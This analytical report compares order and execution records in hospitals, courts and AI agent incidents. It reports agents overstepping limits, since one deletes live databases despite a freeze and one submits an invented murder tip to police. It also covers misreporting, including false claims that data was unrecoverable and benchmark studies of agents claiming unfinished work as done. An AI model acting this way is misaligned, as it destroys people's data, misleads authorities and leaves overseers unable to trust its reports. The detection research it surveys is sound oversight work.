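*Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* (Ni, Lingren and colleagues, 2020) used stored records from a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati instead of observers, who are expensive and see each infusion only once. For nine high-risk medicines, the study compared the doctor's order with the nurse's record of what the baby received and with the pump's log.

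For the 1,397 orders that had both records, the researchers divided each order's history into the periods between changes to the order. This produced 2,638 periods, of which 308 (11.7%) contained a discrepancy:

- In 197, only the pump log differed from the order.
- In 44, only the nurse's entry differed.
- In 67, both differed.

An auditor who compared the orders with the nurses' entries would therefore have found 111 of the 308 and missed the other 197. Of the 682 discrepancies in the full set of pump records, 126 were doses more than double the prescribed amount.

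The denominator changes the result here as well. The same pump logs give a discrepancy rate of 2.9% per pump record, where a new record begins each time someone starts or restarts a pump. Neither figure is an error rate, because the researchers counted a discrepancy whenever a doctor entered a new dose more than 30 minutes after the nurse had given it, even if the dose was correct.

About three in ten pump records lacked a valid patient number or drug name, so they could not be matched reliably to an order. Staff had usually mistyped the number or entered something else, such as the patient's name. A pump also can't detect what is in the bag. In one of the English cases, a nurse had selected Hartmann's solution in the pump's drug library, but the bag contained salt solution, so the log would name the wrong fluid.

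### Connecting the pump to the order

Hospitals can connect their infusion pumps to the electronic record, so that the drug, dose and rate go straight from the order to the pump without a nurse typing them. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, observed 350 infusions at three San Diego hospitals before the pumps were connected and 367 about a year after. Becton Dickinson, which makes pumps, funded the study.

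Total errors fell from 114.6 to 96.5 per 100 infusions (one infusion can have several errors). The paper's conclusion describes this as a 16% reduction in medication administration errors, but the figure includes labelling errors. Administration errors alone fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions. If the connection had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

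Expired drugs were the only individual type of error to fall by a statistically significant amount, from 11 cases to 2. A data link can't affect expiry dates, so staff had probably become more careful for other reasons, such as the extra training, which could also explain some of the other improvements. The link also can't start an infusion that a nurse has forgotten, and omitted drugs rose slightly, from 43 to 47.

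After the change, nurses still programmed 111 of the 367 infusions by hand, and these accounted for 115 of the 149 errors that did not involve labels. This comparison overstates the benefit of automatic programming, because 46 of the 115 errors were drugs that nobody had given, and a pump can't automatically program an infusion that never starts. Wrong doses and rates are a fairer test. They occurred 9 times in the 111 hand-programmed infusions (8%) and 7 times in the 256 automatic ones (3%). The difference is plausible, since the link removes a chance to mistype, but the numbers are small. The link also covers only the initial settings, so if a doctor later changes the rate, the nurse still has to enter it by hand.

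Newer work has not settled how much the connection helps. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration Errors* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Becton Dickinson employees, found three studies, including Skog's, with reductions of 21% to 90% in administration errors. The error rates before connection varied far more than the reductions. Skog and colleagues counted 41 errors per 100 infusions, while a study of two children's facilities in Kentucky counted 39 in 143,997, a rate about 1,500 times lower. Most of that difference must come from how the researchers found and defined errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five before-and-after studies. None had a control group, and the reviewers rated all five at serious risk of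 bias.

The largest recent study, by Afaq and colleagues, covers six hospitals in Texas. According to the abstract in IVTEAM's *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records* (2026), the rate of alerts for doses beyond a pump's absolute limits fell by 50.3% after the pumps were connected to the records. *Impact of Smart Pump Integration with Electronic Medical Records on Clinicians' Bedside Productivity* (Colunga, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 343,347 infusions before the change and 989,709 after it in the same hospital system. These alerts do not measure how often doses match orders, because a pump raises no alert for a wrong dose within its limits and may raise one for an unusual dose that the doctor intended.

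Nurses at the Texas hospitals used automatic pump programming only 53.4% of the time. *Collaboration to Remove Barriers to Pump Integration With the Electronic Health Record* describes a project at seven hospitals that raised use of the link between pumps and health records from 79.4% to 91.8%. An organisation that connects two systems therefore still needs to measure how often its staff use the connection.

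### How often judges follow risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider such a score, according to The Intercept (2020).

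The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied what happened next in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. According to The Intercept's account of her results, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. The law still required the scores, so judges had apparently drifted back towards their old habits. An evaluation soon after the reform would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained five years later.

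Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations. RAND, in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (2024), found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from a recommendation often gave more weight to the defendant's criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

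A recommendation can influence judges even if it contains no new information. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, which added explicit recommendations to its risk scores in June 2011. In Albright's analysis, a recommendation for lenient bail made lenient bail 50% more common among defendants with the same risk. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to 30% of cases. Albright attributes the effect to judges facing milder consequences for a release that goes badly if the official advice supported it.

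This seems to conflict with *Roadblock to Reform*, a report from the American Constitution Society (2018), which found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. But the two studies measured different outcomes. Albright looked at the type of bail, and a defendant who gets easier terms may have been able to pay the old ones anyway. The early effect in Kentucky also faded, so the results depend on the period each study covers.

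If Albright is right that recommendations shield judges from blame, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that judges reviewed the cases carefully. An average rate can also hide patterns in when judges depart from recommendations. Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

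A judge's decision can match a recommendation without being influenced by it, because the judge might have made the same decision anyway. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, separated agreement from influence. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but showed them to the judge only in even-numbered cases. The court numbered cases in the order they arrived, so this method was nearly random. The assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

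Suppose judges make the recommended decision in 75% of cases when they see the scores and in 70% when they don't. The log would show 75% agreement, but only 5 percentage points would be due to the scores. In the actual trial, Imai and colleagues found that showing the scores had little overall effect on decisions. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since a judge who sees scores in half the cases may learn to reason the same way in the other half.

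A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made, so not every departure from them was an error, at least in this county.

### Telling a lost instruction from a deliberate departure

Suppose a defendant's score on Monday leads to a recommendation of release without bail, but the defendant is still in jail on Tuesday. At least four different sequences of events could explain this.

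| What happened | Kind of mismatch | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never saw the score. | The recommendation did not reach the judge | The file as the judge saw it |
| The judge saw the score and set cash bail, which the defendant can't pay. | Deliberate departure | The judge's decision and reasons |
| The judge ordered release, but the jail never received the order. | Failure to execute | The court's order and the jail's log |
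| The judge ordered release, but another county also wants the defendant held. | Separate restriction | The jail's reason for custody |

As in the account-freeze example, a log of recommendations can't distinguish between these histories, even alongside a list of the people in jail. The Dane County trial deliberately created the first history in every odd-numbered case. Adding the judge's decision identifies the third and fourth as cases in which the judge agreed with the score, but doesn't separate the first from the second. To separate those, the court has to keep a record of what the judge saw. A newer trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties comes close to this. The judges there made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and *Triage Score* (2026) describes how the researchers obtained the police affidavits and other materials the judges had read.

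Hospital nurses sometimes deviate from orders on purpose. Lyons and colleagues heard of nurses who gave fluids before a doctor was available to prescribe them, and of several who corrected an inaccurate prescription without getting the order changed. Some of these deviations probably protected patients.

In one case, doctors consulted the pharmacy, microbiologists and the manufacturer, then prescribed the antibiotic piperacillin/tazobactam over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. The nurses assumed the unusual duration was a mistake and gave the drug over three to five minutes, the most common way to give it. The doctors had recorded their decision in the patient's notes, but the nurses had not read them.

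## Incident reports of AI agents acting across connected systems

An AI agent, unlike an infusion pump, chooses its own operations, and a single login may let it perform them in several systems. When an agent does something that nobody approved, the public usually hears about it from the person who lost data or from the company that ran the agent. The accounts of three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to trace each one from the task to the effect. In two, an agent deleted a company's live database, and in the third, an agent sent the police an invented witness statement.

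### The Replit database deletion

Replit runs an online service in which an AI agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the service and posting about the results. According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" was in force to prevent any change to live systems. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database of data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

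Replit's AI agent deleted a user's production database without approval. The user, Lemkin, says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent still had the access it needed to change the database, so this freeze seems to have existed only as a written instruction to the model. If the database itself had enforced the freeze, it would have rejected the deletion command.

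Lemkin then questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its replies. SFist (2025) reports that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and gave panic as the reason. The agent also wrongly told him that the data was gone forever and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Vanlightly, in a blog post about recovering from AI mistakes, recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

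A false report about recovery can do more damage than the original mistake, because someone who believes the data is gone may stop looking for it. In this case the false report delayed the recovery, according to *Replit*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent at first, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback function. But the documentation didn't make clear whether a rollback would restore the live data he had lost. It said that a rollback covers database changes but also that it affects the "development environment", so he could only find out by trying it.

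Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published a detailed account the next day:

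1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across login details that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It used an access token, a code that works like a password for software, which PocketOS had created for managing web domains.
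4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the live database.

Nobody had asked for a deletion, the agent did not request approval, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

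When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. It also quoted one of its safety rules, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, a program for managing versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. Crane concluded that such rules are only advisory and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits.

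### Two accounts of the token and the backups

Railway replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab. He confirmed the command, the token and the lack of any delay, but his account differs from Crane's on two points.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can cover just one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave a token more access than the work required.

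A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, so Crane's claim that Railway had no way to narrow a token appears to be wrong. But the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of the account they cover, and he mentions no way to limit them to certain operations. Crane's complaint seems justified on that point, because a token for managing the live system's web domains might still have been able to delete its database.

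Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane's announcement that Sunday that Railway had recovered the data supports Abdelwahab's account. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

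The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap in the data remained after the recovery. This probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote while PocketOS was running on the old backup. Abdelwahab says the customer got all the data back, and Tom's Hardware quotes a later post in which Crane welcomed the recovery without mentioning a gap.

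Another Railway customer lost a live database through the same operation eleven days before PocketOS did. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, the customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The customer seems to have made this mistake without an agent, so the missing safeguard was dangerous for people too. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, that customer's data may also have been recoverable, despite the employee's answer.

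Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems by hand, already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface did not. Whether a deletion could be undone therefore depended on how someone carried it out. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to the deletion of backups.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The third incident happened during a test in which the AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in the tip form and submitted it. The text claimed that the writer had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Anthropic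 noted that the page contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic's instructions for the test barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or "submit[ting] anything destructive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, which left the model to decide whether an invented sighting in a murder case was destructive. No person reviewed the text before the model submitted it.

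Neither organisation noticed for ten weeks. The website stored the tip, which had blank name and contact fields, and sent the police a notification email that a filter marked as spam. Anthropic had started reviewing old test records in July, beginning with its cybersecurity tests, and reached the records of this test on 28 September. It stopped the test that day but did not inform the police until 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

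The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also reports, while Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The company met the police on 8 October, so the two may be referring to different conversations. On either date, the warning came more than a week after the discovery.

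Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve grieving families. These positions are compatible, since the tip never reached a detective, but a detective who read it could not have told from the text that it was an example.

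The police credited their human review process with limiting the damage, but by their own account, the spam filter stopped this tip before anyone could review it. The filter might also have stopped a tip from a genuine witness who left no contact details. The website would still have accepted that witness's message, just as the hospital software in Spokane accepted orders that no clinic received.

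In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because, according to the company, it expected one more confirmation page. The instruction was clear, but following it required knowing which click was the last one, which varies by website. Novaknown also cites news reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

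### What the connections between systems added

Every operation in the PocketOS deletion worked. The token was valid, and Railway's system ran the command it received. More reliable steps would therefore not have prevented the loss, unlike in the compounding described earlier, where each extra step adds another chance of failure. If the agent's explanation is right, the cause was a single wrong assumption at the start, that the volume belonged only to staging, and no later step checked it.

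The token allowed a problem in a test system to reach the live one. It could be used both to manage web domains and to delete the customer database, a power that a person hired to manage domains would rarely get. Replit had similarly connected its agent's development work to live data, and later announced that it would separate them. Railway's system also linked each volume to its backups, so one command removed both from the customer's view.

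Repairing one system can create a mismatch with another. After PocketOS loaded its old backup, some new customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. Recovering the newer data presumably made most of that work unnecessary, but an organisation without a recent backup would have had to do all of it.

In Philadelphia, the connected systems belonged to two organisations that had no reason to compare their records. Anthropic had logs of a model submitting a form, and the police had an anonymous tip. Anyone comparing the two would have matched them at once, but the police didn't know there was another record to check.

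Determining who acted is also harder in these cases. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request exactly like a command from a person or a routine script. If Railway's log identifies the sender only by the token, an auditor would attribute the deletion to PocketOS's account but could not tell whether an employee or an agent had sent the request.

### Who supplied the evidence

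For each incident, a second organisation confirmed the central event. The details of the task and the instructions come mostly from one side.

| Incident | First account | What a second party confirmed | What rests mainly on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin's posts and screenshots | Replit: its agent deleted live data | Lemkin's instructions to the agent |
| PocketOS | Crane's post | Railway: the token, the command and the immediate deletion | The task and the agent's explanation |
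| Philadelphia | Anthropic's test records | Police: the tip was in their website's records | The instructions for the test |

Crane wrote his post just after losing his customers' data, while he was consulting lawyers. The post isn't fully consistent, since it quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive and later says that the executive had not personally responded in public. Abdelwahab's post is partly an advertisement for Railway's tools. He claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through one of them because it offers only a fixed set of operations, but an agent could still use a permitted operation on the wrong object. The Deep Dive found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion, and an independent record of what the agent did before it contacted Railway would most likely have to come from one of them.

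Anthropic also had an interest in describing its incidents mildly. But it disclosed a false tip that nobody else had discovered, and the disclosure brought criticism from the police and national press coverage. That makes its account of the basic facts more credible than its judgment that the impact was minimal.

The agents' own explanations deserve the least weight. Crane calls his agent's explanation a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record", but the model generated it afterwards, and like an agent's closing message, it is not a log of what happened. Lemkin could try a rollback and find that the Replit agent's statement about it was false, but he had no such test for its statement that it had panicked.

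News reports can introduce errors. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, although the two are separate companies, which would mislead a reader trying to work out who was responsible for the missing safeguard. According to the AI Incident Database, the Replit deletion reportedly caused "significant data loss". This is hard to reconcile with Vanlightly's account of a successful rollback, unless it refers to the period before the recovery.

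### Collections and surveys

Several groups collect incidents like these. The AI Incident Database files news articles under the event they describe, so several articles about the Replit deletion count as one incident. Crane's post also lists five other complaints about Cursor. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane says a Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in that case. Because Crane had just lost a database, he had good reason to look for similar failures rather than uneventful sessions.

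The same applies to collections by companies that sell protection. A total such as the 188 cases gathered by Cyera, a data security company, gives no failure rate, just like the count of undelivered VA orders. The total also depends on what counts as an incident. If it includes leaks, attacks by outsiders and wrong answers from chatbots, only some of the cases are gaps between what was approved and what happened. A survey figure such as "half of firms had an incident" is a share of the firms that answered, not of tasks, so a firm with one failure in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one every day. Firms that have had trouble may also be more likely to answer, and a sponsor that sells security software benefits from a high number.

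Anthropic's search of its own test records comes closer to a proper count, because the company looked for problems whether or not anyone had complained. But even with the number of runs searched, a rate of problems calculated from it would apply only to tests that sent models to random web pages, which few businesses do.

One confirmed incident is still enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. After the deletions had happened, Masad wrote that the one at Replit "should never be possible", and Cooper first replied to Crane that the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The companies' responses are further evidence that the access existed. Replit announced separate databases, Railway delayed its deletions, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

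How long a gap lasts seems to depend heavily on whether it harms someone who would notice. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes because his business had stopped working. The false tip disrupted nothing at Anthropic or the police, and it took 72 days to find. Railway's 48-hour delay would save a database whose owner notices the loss the same day, but a similar delay on the police website would have expired ten weeks before anyone found the tip.

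## Experiments on agents that report work they have not done

The false tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for ten weeks because nobody was comparing the model's actions with its instructions. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison for every run. They build a simulated business with a database, a rulebook and tools, and give an AI agent a task such as cancelling a flight and refunding the fare. Another language model usually plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the state a correct run would leave, and the researchers compare that result with the agent's final message. If the agent told the customer that the refund was on its way but the database contains no refund, the run is a false success.

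### 616 false successes in 9,876 runs

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 8,146 runs, the database ended in the right state. Advani sorted the other 1,730 by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a false success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Advani found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

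| Business | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

Agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failed runs, which made up 6% of all runs. A manager who reads the agents' messages needs to know what share of success claims are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. If some successful runs ended without one, the share is higher.

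The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but a model that rarely fails can have a high share and still mislead few customers. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This finding covers only one model and doesn't show that reasoning makes false success more likely in general.

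A manual check of 200 labels agreed with the wording rule in 91.5% of cases. But the rule can't distinguish a claim about an action that never happened from an accurate report of the wrong action. If an agent refunds the wrong order and says "your refund has been processed", the run counts as a false success even though the sentence is true. The customer's task is unfinished either way, but an auditor would find a tool call for the refund only if the agent had refunded the wrong order.

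### Why telecom had so few

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether the phone works again. Only 15 of the 442 failed telecom runs were false successes. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only business in the data where the customer could check.

Telecom also differed from the airline and the shop. Agents failed in 11% of telecom runs, half the rate for the other two, and the tasks involved faulty devices instead of orders and bookings. An agent that can't fix a phone may also be more likely to offer a transfer to a human, which the wording rule counts as an honest failure. To isolate the effect of checking, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

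A comparison of different kinds of agent is consistent with the hypothesis but has the same weakness. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check would expose them.

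### Agents that record their own success

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents work by writing code, and at the end they can record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents recorded 1,425 (75.8%) as successes.

This figure excludes most of the 8,190 available runs. Advani left out two of the four agent designs, whose records carried no information because they never included a failure, and any runs that stopped without recording anything. Based on the published totals for the other two designs, false successes made up about 41% of their 3,510 runs and about 71% of the 2,014 successes they recorded. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. Because current models complete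 more tasks, they have fewer failures to misreport, and these rates are a poor guide to agents in use today.

### Tools that return "ok"

Some false reports start with a misleading acknowledgement. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance with a tool rigged to return nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the tool's output did not support or gave a false reason for not providing one.

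This never happened when the tool returned an error status, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Some of these answers would do little harm, because the count includes answers that repeated a garbled string as the balance, which a customer would notice. The difference between the two statuses is still large enough to matter to anyone who builds tools for agents. The sample email tool in OpenAI's guide is dangerous in this way because it returns "sent" without sending anything.

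Sethi and colleagues also cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

### Newer models are more cautious about finishing

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested more recent models on the telecom tasks. The agent had to end every message with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. A program then compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated system.

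GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time while it was partly done. Most of the wrong tags in mid-task named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the reverse pattern. They were right at least 74% of the time in mid-task but only 48% to 64% of the time at completion, and every wrong tag at that point named an earlier stage. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error that would otherwise have reduced its score to zero.)

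These models tended to report finished work as unfinished, often when the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. This harms the customer less than a false report of success. But software that relies on the tag might pass a finished task to a second agent, which could repeat the work.

Telecom already had very few false claims of success, so the result doesn't show that newer models have stopped making them. A separate scripted test also shows how easily such claims can return. Wang and colleagues took away a tool that nine models needed and told them that another system would handle the unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that their own part was finished, but that wouldn't help a customer whose account is open and whose card is still off.

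### Why these rates don't apply to a real business

The 6% false-success rate on tau2-bench depends on the mix of tasks and on how often agents fail. Airline and retail tasks alone would have given about 10%, and telecom tasks alone about 0.4%. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from weak ones, and the agents failed 17.5% of these. If they failed only 2% of a company's routine requests and claimed success in 36% of those failures, about 0.7% of all runs would be false successes.

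The 36% might not apply elsewhere either. On AppWorld, the share of failures that agents recorded as successes was highest for the easiest tasks, at 88%, and lowest for the hardest, at 70%. A company with simple tasks might therefore have fewer failures, but its agents might report a smaller share of them.

Simulations also omit much of what happens around a real agent. Their databases usually answer at once, so few replies are lost and few instructions get stuck in a queue. They also leave out the customer who calls back when a refund doesn't arrive, and the nightly checks some companies use to reconcile their records. The first difference would make the rate higher in real use and the second would make it lower, but no benchmark shows which effect is larger. A company that wants to know its own rate has to compare a random sample of its agents' reports with the state of its systems.

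### Language models as judges

Many developers use a second language model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task was completed. Advani tested five such judges on the tau2-bench runs, with five different sets of instructions, and scored them by *AUROC*. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

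The best judge result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Its score fell to 0.58 when the message was included. Giving the judges the benchmark's list of expected actions did not help. The judges apparently took confident language as evidence that the work was done, but false successes contain confident language too.

On AppWorld the best score was 0.54, barely better than guessing. But the judges there saw only a list of program calls, without the data they returned, so an expert might have struggled too. Several judges, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were also old models by late 2026.

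Judges do better when the mistake is visible in the transcript. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 transcripts, most of them synthetic and many with planted mistakes. In one kind of mistake, an email tool returns an error and the agent reports that the email was sent. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for telling risky runs from safe ones, but only 36 for identifying the faulty step and the exact kind of mistake. Such a judge could help an auditor choose which transcripts to read, but the auditor would still have to find the error.

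### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false successes from counts of words and word pairs. On tasks not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges saw no examples.

The AppWorld score is of limited use because the classifier only had to separate false successes from failures that the agents had admitted, which a program can do perfectly by reading the status field. We can infer this from the test sets, which add up to the 1,879 failed runs. The score of 0.83 is more relevant because it comes from separating false successes from real ones.

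Advani reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is misleading. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so the classifier's lead on that measure is still valid.

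The classifier's 72% means that in 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs, of which 50 would be false successes and 50 would be false alarms. It would miss the other 20 false successes.

The classifiers transferred better to new model families than to new businesses. The best method still averaged 0.91 on agents built on a model family missing from the training data. The average fell to about 0.7 when a classifier trained on the airline was tested on the shop, or the reverse, because the vocabulary differs. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised one classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. To get those labels, a company would have to compare a few hundred runs with its own records. If a program can make that comparison, checking every run directly makes more sense than training a classifier to guess the answer.

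### Signals inside the model

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, looked for warning signs in the model's internal calculations instead of its text. They tested agents built on three small open models on tasks that required a file the agent could not open or download, and on similar tasks that could be completed. A run counted as unfaithful if the agent failed to do the task as required but reported that it had, for example after guessing the answer. The run counted as faithful if the agent disclosed that it had used another source.

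Before a model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict from these numbers whether a run was unfaithful. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language model judge on the same runs. The probe's risk scores were higher in unfaithful runs before the agent wrote its final report, so software could intervene while the agent was still working.

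In a further test, a high score triggered a prompt for the agent to check whether it had evidence for its claims. The table shows the share of unfaithful runs.

| Agent's model | Neutral instructions | Told to report failures honestly | Neutral instructions plus probe | Honest instructions plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| Gemma3-12B | 58% | 38% | 19% | 14% |

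The rates are high because many of the tasks were impossible as set. The reports became more honest, but the missing file was still unavailable. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A bank that rents a model from a supplier usually lacks this access, so the supplier would have to run the probe. The three models in the study have only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

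### Correct results reached by improper procedure

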